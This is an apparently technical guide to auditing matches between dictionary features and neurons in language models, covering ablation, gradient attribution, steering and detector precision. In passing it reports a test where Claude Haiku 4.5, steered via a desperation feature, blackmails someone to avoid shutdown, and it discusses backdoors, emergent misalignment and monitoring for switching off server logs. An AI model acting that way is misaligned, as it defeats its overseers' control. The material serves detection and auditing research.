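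Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 and decoder weights of 0.8 on neuron A and 0.6 on neuron B. Each unit of activation adds 0.1 to $m$ for neuron A and 1 for neuron B. Removing the feature lowers neuron A by 1.6 and neuron B by 1.2, so $m$ falls by 0.16 + 1.2 = 1.36. If neuron A is already ablated, removing the feature still lowers $m$ by 1.2, so neuron A carries 12% of the effect and neuron B 88%. Neuron A has the larger decoder weight but the smaller effect on $m$, because decoder weights do not measure how later layers use each neuron.

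Removing a feature can push a ReLU neuron's activation below zero, which never happens in the model itself, so the analyst should check whether the result changes when negative values are reset to zero. If the analyst instead ablates the neuron and recomputes the feature with the encoder, a drop in the feature's activation does not confirm the match, because the drop depends only on the feature's encoder weight for that neuron.

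### When other neurons make up for the loss

Ablating a neuron may have no effect because other neurons can produce the same behaviour. Suppose neurons A and B both have an activation of 1, and either is enough to produce a behaviour, so that $m$ is the smaller of 1 and $A + B$. Setting either neuron to zero leaves $m$ at 1, but setting both to zero reduces it to 0. Testing them one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters.

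Researchers who trace circuits, meaning sets of units that together produce a behaviour, use two measures that reveal this. Arora and colleagues define faithfulness as the share of the behaviour that remains when they ablate everything outside the set, and completeness as the share that remains when they ablate the set itself. A perfect circuit therefore has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. In the example, neuron A alone scores 1 on both measures, so it is sufficient for the behaviour but not necessary. Neurons A and B together have a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

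Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A null result from ablating one neuron is therefore weak evidence against a match. The analyst should also ablate the neuron together with others that have similar output vectors, and ablate those others while leaving the neuron intact.

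Later layers can also change their activations in ways that compensate for the ablated neuron. To check this, the analyst can hold those activations at their original values, which leaves only the neuron's direct effect on the output. If the direct effect is large but the total effect is small, the neuron contributes to the output and later layers are compensating for its removal. If both effects are small even when the likely substitutes are ablated, the match is probably wrong for that behaviour.

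### Comparing the changes in output

A single number such as $m$ can miss part of what a feature does. A fuller test ablates the feature and the neuron separately and compares how each changes the scores of all possible next tokens. Let $\mathbf{a}_i$ be the changes from ablating the feature, $\mathbf{a}_k$ the changes from ablating the neuron, and $p$ the model's original probability for each token. One suitable measure of similarity is a correlation that weights each token by its probability:

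$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_p(\mathbf{a}_i, \mathbf{a}_k)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_p(\mathbf{a}_i)\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\mathbf{a}_k)}}$$

The weighting ignores changes to tokens that had almost no chance of coming next. Without it, those tokens could dominate the comparison, as they did when Bricken and colleagues correlated the output weights of two Arabic features.

A value near 1 confirms the match if the two sets of changes are also similar in size. If the neuron's changes follow the same pattern as the feature's but are a tenth as large, the neuron accounts for only part of the feature's effect. A value near or below zero on most texts refutes the match.

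The test can also detect suppression. In the earlier example of chemistry and safety warnings, neuron C correlated positively with the safety feature even though the feature lowered the neuron's activation. On a token with both topics, the neuron was 6 above its baseline. Removing the safety feature would raise it to 8, while resetting the neuron to its baseline would lower it by 6. If both effects reach the output only through this neuron, the two ablations change the output in opposite directions.

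Ablating a neuron removes every contribution to it, not just the feature's. On that token, most of the change would come from losing the chemistry contribution. The share $C_{ik}$ isolates the safety feature's own path through the neuron, so it is worth computing alongside the ablation effect.

### Gradient attribution

A layer usually has too many pairs of neurons and features to test each pair by ablation on every text. Gradients give an estimate for all of them at once. A single backward pass through the model gives $g_k = \partial m/\partial x_k$, the rate at which $m$ changes with each neuron's activation. With $r_k$ for the value that replaces the neuron when it is ablated, the estimated effects are

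$$\text{neuron } k:\ (x_k - r_k)\,g_k, \qquad \text{feature } i:\ f_i\sum_k D_{ki}\,g_k, \qquad \text{feature } i \text{ through neuron } k:\ f_i D_{ki}\,g_k$$

The effects through individual neurons add up to the feature's total. In the example with weights of 0.8 and 0.6, the effects are 2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.16 and 2 × 0.6 × 1 = 1.2, which match the ablation results. Attribution similarity, which Bricken and colleagues used to compare features, also multiplies an activation by its estimated effect on the output.

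These estimates are exact only if $m$ is linear in the activation. Guo and colleagues tested them on dictionaries trained on the residual streams of GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using eleven tasks that included naming capitals, giving antonyms and doing simple arithmetic. When ablating a single feature had some effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the model's score for the answer would rise or fall in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model. A regression of that score on the feature's activation was correct in only 17–35%.

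The regression failed partly because it used each feature's activation on only the last token of the prompt. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, it predicted an effect of practically zero for about a third of the selected features, almost all of which were never active on that token. Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. Regressions that averaged over positions mostly fixed this problem but still overestimated the effects overall.

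The regression also attributes to a feature the effects of everything that varies with it. For features chosen by a standard importance test, the gradient estimate was typically 2.8–4.6% as large as the regression coefficient. The effects of small interventions matched the gradient estimate almost exactly.

In one example, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that the importance test ranked first hardly changed this probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though this altered the activations only a quarter as much. The gradient predicted both results. Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

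Gradients are less reliable for large changes. When Guo and colleagues added a feature's direction at the strength of its largest observed activation, the gradient estimate nearly always had the right sign. At five times that strength, the actual effect differed from the estimate by more than half the estimate's size for most features. Gradients also miss neurons that can substitute for each other. In the example where one of two neurons is enough, a small change to either has no effect, so both have a gradient of zero. Attribution is therefore best used to shortlist neurons for ablation. The shortlist should include neurons with similar output vectors even if their individual attributions are small.

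### Large weights with no useful effect

A feature and a concept can have similar directions but different effects. In a 2026 experiment with a toy model whose true concepts were known, features in a deliberately weak dictionary matched 22 of the concepts by cosine similarity. For 17 of them, the matching feature never activated when its concept was present alone, so removing the feature could have no effect in those cases. One of these features had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with its concept. In the best dictionary, this happened for 2 of 22 concepts. Across all the matches, cosine similarity and causal effect still had a correlation of 0.66.

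The experiment used only a tiny model and three random seeds per setting, so it gives no estimate of how often this happens in language models. An analyst can also catch most such failures without an intervention by checking whether the feature is active on the right texts.

Weights can mislead even when both units are active at the right times, because many units share a narrow residual stream. The strength of the direct connection between two units is the inner product of the vector one writes and the vector the other reads. With more units than dimensions, some of these products will be large by accident. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies these accidental connections in toy models, and *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, August 2026) identifies them in a trained one-layer transformer with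 2.9 million parameters.

When this model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", it has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" instead points to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight can only make predictions worse. It does little damage because other parts of the model make "utions" very unlikely.

The researchers scored each weight in two ways. Its helpfulness is how much the model's loss rises when they remove it, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the output probabilities, whether for better or worse, which they estimate as

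$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(\mathbf{a})\big]$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ contains the weight's contributions to the next-token scores. Suppose one weight adds 3 to the score of a token with a probability of 0.0001, and another adds 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3. Their effectiveness on that text is about 0.00045 and 0.105, so the smaller weight has more than 200 times the effect. For "IN", the weight to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the best weights. Sorting by effectiveness moved "E" up to second place.

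A feature for newlines in computer code shows another way to misread weights. Its largest positive input weights came from the token's position in the text, but position also reached the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancelled. The feature's weight from the newline token itself was small. Strong negative weights from other whitespace tokens mattered more, because they stopped the feature from responding to those tokens in the same contexts. An analyst who read only the largest positive weights would have wrongly concluded that the feature tracked position.

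Some large weights are helpful rather than accidental. For example, a feature for Chinese text had helpful weights on Chinese punctuation and on the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these were its largest weights. Across the whole model, removing the least effective 70% of weights increased the loss by only about 0.01, and removing weights by effectiveness worked much better than removing the smallest ones. The most effective weights were helpful, but effectiveness could not separate all the helpful weights from the harmful ones.

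These findings apply most directly to output weights and to cosines in the residual stream, where an MLP's output vectors overlap. Decoder weights on neurons don't involve such a narrow space, but they share the more basic limitation that a weight's size doesn't show whether the model uses the connection.

### Activation differences with no effect

Features can also track an outcome closely without influencing it. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, looked for features that respond when a model is wrong or unsure. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B about 7,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, and measured uncertainty by how evenly each model spread its probability over the four answers. They labeled the most certain quarter of answers confident and the least certain quarter uncertain,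 and excluded the rest.

A feature counted as an incorrectness feature if it was significantly more active on confident wrong answers than on confident right ones. It counted as an uncertainty feature if it was more active on uncertain right answers than on confident right ones. Features that passed both tests formed a mixed group. Like correlation, these tests compare activations without changing anything in the model.

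Patel and colleagues then suppressed features one at a time on the last token of each question, using the same subtraction as in $T_i$. Passing activations through the dictionary without suppressing anything left accuracy and uncertainty unchanged, which confirmed that any effect came from the features. Suppressing an incorrectness feature usually had little or no effect. In Llama, 68% of the 137 they tested had almost no effect on accuracy, and the average change was −0.03 percentage points, or about two questions. In Gemma, 42% of 195 had no effect, and the average change was less than one question.

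Suppressing features from the other two groups did affect the models. Suppressing a single uncertainty feature in Llama's last layer lowered accuracy by 10.2 points. For the mixed group, Patel and colleagues kept the features whose removal reduced uncertainty without lowering accuracy, then suppressed them together on questions they had not used for the selection. With 55 features suppressed, Llama's accuracy rose from 61.9% to 63.0% and its uncertainty fell by 75%. Suppressing random active features, chosen by the same rule, barely changed accuracy or uncertainty. Suppressing the selected mixed features in Gemma raised its accuracy by only 0.2 points.

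The incorrectness features may have been more likely than the others to appear inert because their signal was weak. Their activations differed between right and wrong answers by less than 0.8 standard deviations, while some uncertainty features differed by more than 6. The label was also fragile. When the researchers split the questions at the median uncertainty, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features kept it, and most of the rest moved to the mixed group. Suppressing one feature at a time could also miss features that substitute for each other, and the experiment did not intervene on earlier tokens. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that these features might matter in other tasks or under other interventions.

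A feature with little effect of its own can still be useful for prediction. Three mixed features from one middle layer were enough to predict whether the model would be right. When the model answered only the 53% of questions that these features indicated were safest, its accuracy rose from 62% to 81%. Similarly, a strong correlation between a neuron and a feature can help detect a behaviour without showing that either causes it.

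### Circuits made of neurons or features

If dictionary features were much better units of computation than neurons, a model's behaviour should depend on far fewer features than neurons. Arora and colleagues tested this on subject–verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". Each sentence had a partner that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. They scored units by attribution on 300 pairs for each of four sentence types, then ablated all but the highest-scoring units on 40 new pairs. They measured behaviour as the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms.

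The attribution method affected the comparison. With integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several steps between the partner's activation and the original, circuits needed somewhat more neurons than dictionary features. Arora and colleagues also used RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear parts with linear approximations around each input before calculating gradients. RelP needs one backward pass instead of the ten they used for integrated gradients. With RelP, the gap closed, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. They counted the same neuron on two tokens as two units. They ran all the final tests on the original model.

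The dictionaries in this comparison came from the MLP outputs, attention outputs and residual stream, not from the neuron activations. The result also doesn't show whether the 200 neurons correspond one to one with features. A few hundred neurons and a few hundred features could produce the same behaviour even if individual neurons and features contribute to it differently. But the result means that an analyst who finds no close match for a feature can still look for a small group of neurons that produces the same effect.

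A second experiment tested what particular neurons do. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Attribution identified 257 neurons for this question, and Arora and colleagues picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer as expected. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Scaling the group for the general idea of a state did not change the top answer, even though its neurons had convincing descriptions.

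One neuron in the "say a capital" group had a large effect by itself. Rescaling it made the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most of 50 similar questions. So although a step in the model's reasoning often involves several neurons, a single neuron is sometimes a good match for one.

### What makes a neuron fire and what it adds

A neuron can respond to many different inputs, but it always adds a multiple of the same output vector. Shone and Dunlap therefore describe neurons by what they add as well as by what activates them, and test these descriptions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They found that an output vector kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

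The neuron that adds "John" in two unrelated contexts looks polysemantic from its inputs alone, and an automated description of what activates it doesn't mention the name. The finding that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once suggests that many other neurons have similarly consistent outputs. Tigges and colleagues reached a similar view by tracing which earlier neurons activate a neuron and which later ones use its output. Most of the neurons they studied had either one role or one that mattered far more than the others.

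This changes how to interpret a neuron that correlates weakly with many features. In the earlier example, ten features divided one neuron's activity among them, and each correlated with it at only 0.30. If those features represented ten contexts in which "John" is likely to come next, all of them could still act on the output mainly through that neuron. An analyst can test this by computing $C_{ik}$ for each feature on its own texts. High values for all ten would mean that the neuron has one function, which the dictionary has split by context. Low values would mean that the features act mostly through other neurons, despite their correlation with this one.

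The same output vector can still serve different purposes in different texts. For example, Bricken and colleagues' neuron for several non-English languages might raise the scores of both Arabic and Hebrew tokens, although only one script is likely in any given text. Ablating the neuron would then mainly lower the scores of Arabic tokens in Arabic text and of Hebrew tokens in Hebrew text. The analyst should therefore compare the output changes separately for each feature's texts and for the neuron's positive and negative activations.

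## Choosing a measure for an audit

An auditor needs to decide how a match will be used before measuring it, because the neuron that best detects a feature may not be the one that carries the feature's influence on the output. The table lists six purposes, the measure that suits each, and the likely problem with using a different one.

| Purpose | Suitable measure | Likely mistake with another measure |
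|---|---|---|
| Detecting a feature with a neuron | Precision and recall on the monitored text, with correlation for a shortlist | A neuron chosen by weight gives many false alarms |
| Steering through a neuron | Output weights, then an intervention | A neuron chosen by correlation responds to the topic but doesn't change the output |
| Explaining why a neuron fired | Standardised weights, and contributions on that input | Correlation credits a feature that merely accompanies the cause |
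| Claiming that a feature is not a neuron | Both weight and correlation, plus a search for small groups | A low value on one measure hides a match |
| Looking for rare dangerous behaviour | Raw weight and shift when active | Correlation makes a strong relationship look negligible |
| Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning | Both weight and correlation, on the same text | A change in the text looks like a change in the neuron |

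### Detecting a feature with a neuron

Monitoring a model's internal activity has become more important as models do more reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now works on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words. A neuron is a convenient monitor because the model already computes its activation, but this saves little computation, since a dictionary feature takes only one inner product per token.

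A neuron used to detect a feature needs to be active when the feature is active and inactive otherwise, whatever the reason for the association. Correlation measures this better than a decoder weight does, because a neuron with a large weight may also respond to dozens of other features. But a detector also needs a threshold, and correlation doesn't show how many errors the detector will make at that threshold. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) evaluated neurons by precision, the share of detections that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases detected.

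Precision depends heavily on how common the feature is. Suppose a neuron's alarm goes off on 90% of the tokens where the feature is active and 1% of other tokens. If the feature is active on 10% of tokens, 91% of alarms are correct, but if it is active on 0.1%, only 8% are. An auditor should therefore measure precision on the text that the alarm will monitor.

The two kinds of error also help identify what the neuron responds to. As Gurnee and colleagues explain, high recall with low precision suggests the neuron responds to several things or to something more general than the target. High precision with low recall suggests it responds to something narrower, such as French nouns when the target is French.

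These conclusions depend on the negative examples. If an auditor compares politicians' names with random tokens, a neuron for people in general will look like a neuron for politicians. If the negative examples are all names of other people, a neuron for politics in general will also look like a neuron for politicians. The test set needs both kinds of negative example. It should also have labels for the concept itself, at least on a sample, because the feature may miss cases through absorption.

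Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose their detectors, based on the passages that most activated each neuron, an automated description of it, and a reading of its output vector. Trained classifiers usually did better, so an auditor who has labels should probably train one too.

### Steering through a neuron

Steering means changing a model's activations as it runs in order to push its output in some direction. Here the useful quantity is what the neuron adds to later computation. A feature's direction in neuron space produces an output vector of its own, which is a sum over neurons:

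$$\mathbf{q}_i = \sum_k D_{ki}\,\mathbf{o}_k$$

Changing neuron $k$ alone can only add a multiple of $\mathbf{o}_k$, so the cosine between $\mathbf{o}_k$ and $\mathbf{q}_i$ shows how closely that change can match the feature's effect. The feature in the ablation example has decoder weights of 0.8 on neuron A and 0.6 on neuron B. If the neurons' output vectors are at right angles and have lengths of 0.1 and 1, the feature's output vector has components of 0.08 and 0.6. Its cosine is 0.13 with neuron A and 0.99 with neuron B, so neuron B is a much better choice.

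An auditor who chose by correlation might pick a unit that only detects its topic, without influencing the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scores these two roles separately for dictionary features in Gemma 2. Both scores use a list of the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction most promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how much a large boost to the feature promotes the listed tokens after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

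Features rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but an output score of almost zero. Boosting it had no useful effect, and at high strength the model just repeated "school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Boosting it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. In general, features in the first half of the model had high input scores, and features in the last third had high output scores.

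On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the result for Gemma 2 9B from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. Prompting the model scored about 1.07. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement by comparing their results with the 0.19 and 0.14 that AxBench had reported. Their unfiltered features already scored higher than those earlier results, so the filter accounts for only part of the gain.

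*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found that, on three models, choosing features by how much they changed the model's confidence in its predictions worked better than choosing them by the output score. Both scores come from interventions, which may be why they work.

Activation statistics are informative but less reliable. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) ranked features by how differently they behaved on examples with and without the desired behaviour. They then built 32 sets, each combining the top 50 features with 50 drawn at random from the next 100. Some of these sets steered Gemma 2 2B better than the top 100 did. One likely reason is feature splitting, which can leave some useful parts of a concept with low ranks.

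To remedy this, they included features whose decoder directions were close to those of the top-ranked features. With one ranking method, this raised the success rate for making text less toxic from 80.8% to 85.3% on Llama 2 7B, but by only 0.02 points on Gemma. Weight similarity can therefore help find features that an activation ranking missed, but the benefit varies.

Direct output weights have limits too, because a unit can also act through later features. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) describes two features that both respond to "green" and directly promote "green" tokens. The model answers "Green" when asked the colour of grass. Inhibiting one feature changes the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other has no effect.

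The two features differed in the later features they connected to. The one with no effect connected mostly to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes, and the other connected to features for naming colours. When the researchers asked for the hexadecimal value of green instead, inhibiting the feature that had shown no effect changed the answer to the code for blue.

They ranked these connections with a measure called TWERA. It adjusts the weight between two features for how often they are active together, so it uses both kinds of information compared here. To test TWERA, they collected ten groups of three to five similar features, only one of which steered the model on a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group from most to least likely to steer the model. In the table, a score of 0 means Claude always ranked the right feature first, and random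 guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average rank of the right feature |
|---|---|
| Texts that most activate it | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

For a group of four, 0.355 corresponds to an average position of about 2.1, compared with 2.5 for guessing. The connections help, but the gain is small and comes from only ten groups, so they can't replace an intervention.

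The note also gives an example from an audit that used a test scenario in which Claude Haiku 4.5 can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, but generally refuses. Of several features related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Boosting that feature made the model blackmail, and boosting the others did not.

Good reconstruction doesn't predict successful steering either. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tested 15 dictionaries for steering a model of astronomical images. All of them did better than random directions, but only two did better than simply using the difference between the average activations in two conditions. How well a dictionary reconstructed activations didn't predict which would work.

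Shone and Dunlap used neurons' output vectors for steering and found that they worked about as well as trained methods. An auditor can therefore shortlist neurons by output vector and then test whether they affect the behaviour in question, as in the ablations described earlier.

### Explaining why a neuron fired

To explain a neuron's activation on a single token, an auditor needs each feature's contribution on that token. A feature's contribution is its decoder weight for that neuron multiplied by the difference between its activation and its average activation. These contributions, plus the difference between the reconstruction error and its average, add up to the difference between the neuron's activation and its average.

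Suppose a neuron is 5 above its average on some token. A feature for legal language contributes 4.2, a feature for dates contributes 1.1, all other features together contribute −0.6, and the error is 0.3. Legal language is then the main explanation. If the error were 3, the dictionary would leave most of that difference unexplained, even if its features looked convincing.

Standardised weights show which features usually make the neuron vary. They are less useful for a single token, because a feature with a large standardised weight may be inactive on that token, and most of the neuron's activation may come from a rare feature with a small one.

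Correlation is misleading for either question. On text about chemical hazards, an auditor relying on it would conclude that safety warnings raise neuron C, when they lower it. Even the correct contributions describe the reconstruction, not the cause of the activation. To find the cause, an auditor has to trace earlier neurons or features and change them.

### Claiming that a feature is not a neuron

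The claim that a feature matches no neuron is harder to support than the claim that it matches one, because it covers every neuron in the layer. Correlation and weight similarity can each be low for a real match, so the auditor should report the highest value of each over all neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately where neurons have both.

Even when both maximums are low, a small group of neurons may still determine the feature together. In the earlier example with two channels, $x_1 = s + n$ and $x_2 = n$. If the signal $s$ has a standard deviation of 1 and the disturbance $n$ has a standard deviation of 3, the signal correlates at 0.32 with the first channel and 0 with the second. A feature related to two neurons in this way would look distinct from both, although subtracting the second neuron's activation from the first's would recover it exactly.

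Gurnee and colleagues searched for such groups with sparse probes, which are linear classifiers limited to $k$ neurons. Testing every group soon becomes impractical as $k$ grows, because a layer of 512 neurons has about 22 million groups of three and 288 billion groups of five. One shortcut is to start with the neurons whose average activations differ most between positive and negative examples, fit a classifier, drop the neurons with the smallest weights, and repeat. For small $k$, they could also use an optimisation method that is guaranteed to find the best group among the neurons that passed an initial filter.

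A filter based on average differences would discard the second channel, because its average is the same whether or not the signal is present, so it is better to also include neurons with large encoder weights. The auditor can then regress the feature on groups of one, two, four and eight neurons, measure the explained variance on other documents, and compare it with the variance explained by the same number of random mixtures of neurons.

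The expected group size depends on the model and the layer. In seven Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, Gurnee and colleagues found that early layers often represented features with combinations of neurons, while middle layers seemed to have single neurons for broader properties such as the language of a text. inneratom-ai found that larger models use more neurons per token, which is a reason to search for larger groups in them. The claim should state its limits, for example "no group of up to eight neurons explained more than 30% of the feature's variance".

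### When the text changes

Audits often compare ordinary text with text selected for its relevance to a particular danger, so it matters which measures are unaffected by the change in text. Factor analysts have studied a similar problem, in which an analysis is repeated on a selected subgroup of people. If the selection depends only on the factors, the unstandardised weights stay the same, but the correlations can change.

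Suppose the average error $e_k$ is zero for every combination of feature activations, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated with each feature. If the auditor keeps or drops tokens based only on their feature activations, the average error within each combination is still zero. Then $\mathbb{E}[e_k f_i]$ is still zero on the selected text, so the old decoder weights still solve the regression.

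Suppose the selection lowers the correlation between the factors from 0.6 to 0 without changing their variances. The variable with weights (0.7, 0) keeps those weights, but its correlations with the factors change from (0.70, 0.42) to (0.70, 0). An auditor who compared only correlations would think the variable had lost its connection to Factor 2, even though its weight on that factor was already 0.

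Standardised weights can also mislead, because they depend on how much each feature and neuron varies. Suppose a feature adds 3 to a neuron whose other activity is independent and has a standard deviation of 1. When the feature is on for 1% of tokens, both the correlation and the standardised weight are 0.29. When it is on for 20%, both are 0.77. The shift when the feature is active, measured in standard deviations of the neuron, falls from 2.9 to 1.9 because the feature itself makes the neuron vary more. To compare shifts across texts, the auditor should divide by the same standard deviation each time.

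The result rests on Lawley's theorem about selection. *A Note on Invariance in Three-Mode Factor Analysis* (Bloxom, 1967) extended the theorem to a related model under two conditions: the regression on the selection variables must be linear, and its errors must have the same spread everywhere. The second condition keeps the error variance fixed as well as the weights.

Selecting tokens by the neuron's own activation distorts the estimated weights. Suppose a neuron averages 5 on tokens with a feature and 3 on tokens without it, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 0.95 in each group. If the auditor keeps only tokens where the neuron exceeds 4, the averages become about 5.3 and 4.5, so the difference shrinks from 2 to 0.8. A neuron's strongest examples are therefore a poor sample for estimating weights. Selecting text by feature activations causes a milder form of the same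 problem, so selecting by topic or source is safer.

The dictionary must also still fit the new text. Stored decoder weights don't change with the text, so comparing them doesn't test the fit. The auditor has to check that the reconstruction error hasn't grown, that the error remains uncorrelated with the features, and that a fresh regression on the new text gives similar weights.

New combinations of familiar concepts can be enough to cause a failure. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tests this with toy data in which the true concepts are known. When concepts appeared in combinations missing from the training data, sparse autoencoders failed to recover them, even in an example where training used the correct concept activations. Sparse coding, which searches for the best activations separately for each input, recovered them. Linear classifiers had a related problem, because a classifier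 for one concept could rely on another that always occurred with it in training. Choosing a neuron by correlation carries the same risk, since the neuron may respond to the other concept.

### Looking for rare dangerous behaviour

Suppose a feature for some dangerous behaviour is active on one token in 100,000 and adds 10 to a neuron whose other activity has a standard deviation of 1. If the feature is independent of that other activity, the correlation and the standardised weight are both only 0.03, because the feature is so rare.

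Yet the neuron might be an excellent detector. If its other activity were normally distributed, an alarm threshold of 5 would catch nearly every case, and 97% of alarms would be correct. Real neurons produce extreme values more often than a normal distribution predicts. If other inputs exceeded the threshold on one token in 10,000, only 9% of alarms would be correct, but the auditor would still need to review only about 1/10,000 of the text.

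The raw weight and the shift when active don't have this problem. The raw weight is available even when the text contains no example of the behaviour, but to interpret it the auditor needs a plausible activation strength, ideally from a few real or constructed examples. Weights of very rare features are often poorly trained, so a large one is a reason to construct such examples rather than a finding on its own.

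In text where the behaviour makes up 10% of tokens, the same neuron would have a correlation of 0.95. This shows that the neuron responds strongly to the behaviour, but it would be wrong to report 0.95 as the correlation in everyday use. The auditor can estimate recall on the constructed text and the false alarm rate on ordinary text, then combine them using a realistic frequency for the behaviour.

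### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change how often a feature is active, which other features are active with it, or how a neuron relates to it. To distinguish these changes, an auditor can run the original and fine-tuned models on the same text, apply the same dictionary to both, and regress each model's neuron activations on the features. If the correlation changes but the regression weight stays the same, the change is probably in how often the features are active or which ones are active together. If the weight changes, either the neuron's role has changed or the dictionary no longer fits the fine-tuned model.

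Both measures miss a constant change in a neuron's activation. If fine-tuning raised the activation by 2 on every token, the neuron's correlations and regression weights would not change. This matters because Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves strong biases in a model's activations, which reveal the subject even on the first few tokens of random text. A comparison should therefore include the change in each neuron's average activation and use some text unrelated to the suspected behaviour.

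Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which requires no dictionary. They used models with known flaws: backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off; emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely; and subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it. They identified neurons behind the trained behaviour and built auditing methods that detect the behaviour from the weights. Fine-tuning reused functions the neurons had acquired in the original training, so a description of a neuron made before fine-tuning may remain useful.

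They also examined models that others had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and those whose effect generalised seemed to work somewhat like a backdoor. In such a case, low activity on the forbidden topic would be poor evidence that the knowledge was gone. An auditor would have to test whether restoring the relevant neurons restored the answers.

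### A worked audit entry

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dictionary has a feature for requests to switch off a server's activity logs, and the auditor is considering whether neuron 212 matches it. A second feature, for server administration in general, is active on 1% of tokens, including 80% of the tokens where the logging feature is active. Each feature has a constant activation when it is on, and both raise the neuron's activation. The rest of the neuron's activity is normally distributed and independent of both features, and the neuron's overall standard deviation is 1.

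| Measurement on 40 million tokens | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the logging feature | 0.1% | There are 40,000 examples, though the auditor should check how many documents they come from |
| Raw decoder weight | 0.50; next largest on any neuron, 0.21 | This is the feature's main neuron, but it has only 25% of the squared weight |
| Standardised weight | 0.06 | The feature directly explains little of the neuron's variation |
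| Activation correlation | 0.14; highest with any neuron, 0.19 | No neuron tracks the feature closely |
| Indirect part of the correlation | 0.07 | About half of the association comes through server administration |
| Shift when active | 4.4, or 2.0 within server administration | The neuron responds strongly, and partly to the feature itself |
| Alarm when the neuron is 4 above baseline | Recall 69%, precision 34% | The neuron can select text for review but can't identify the behaviour alone |
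| One token, 4.6 above baseline | Server administration 3.0, logging 2.0, other features 0.1, error −0.5 | Server administration is the largest contributor on this token |
| Cosine of the output vectors | 0.22 | Steering through the neuron would mostly do something else |
| Share of the feature's effect through the neuron | 15%; about 1% for random neurons | The neuron carries part of the effect |
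| Best group of eight neurons | 71% of the feature's variance; 6% for random mixtures | The feature is not one neuron, but a small group largely reproduces it |
| Same text after fine-tuning | Frequency 0.3%, correlation 0.24, refitted weight 0.50 | The feature is more common, and its direct link to the neuron is unchanged |

Nearly all of the false alarms come from ordinary server administration, so the alarm would be less precise where that topic is common. If the auditor moved it to a coding assistant where server administration made up 20% of tokens, with the logging feature's frequency and overlap unchanged, precision would fall from 34% to about 2% and the correlation from 0.14 to 0.08. The decoder weight would still be 0.50.

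For monitoring, the auditor should use the feature or the group of eight neurons, after testing both on labelled requests. Neuron 212 is also a poor choice for steering. The last row of the table matters most for safety, because the feature became three times as common on identical text. The auditor should read the tokens where it is newly active, and check whether suppressing the feature changes what the fine-tuned model does when someone asks it to switch off the logs.
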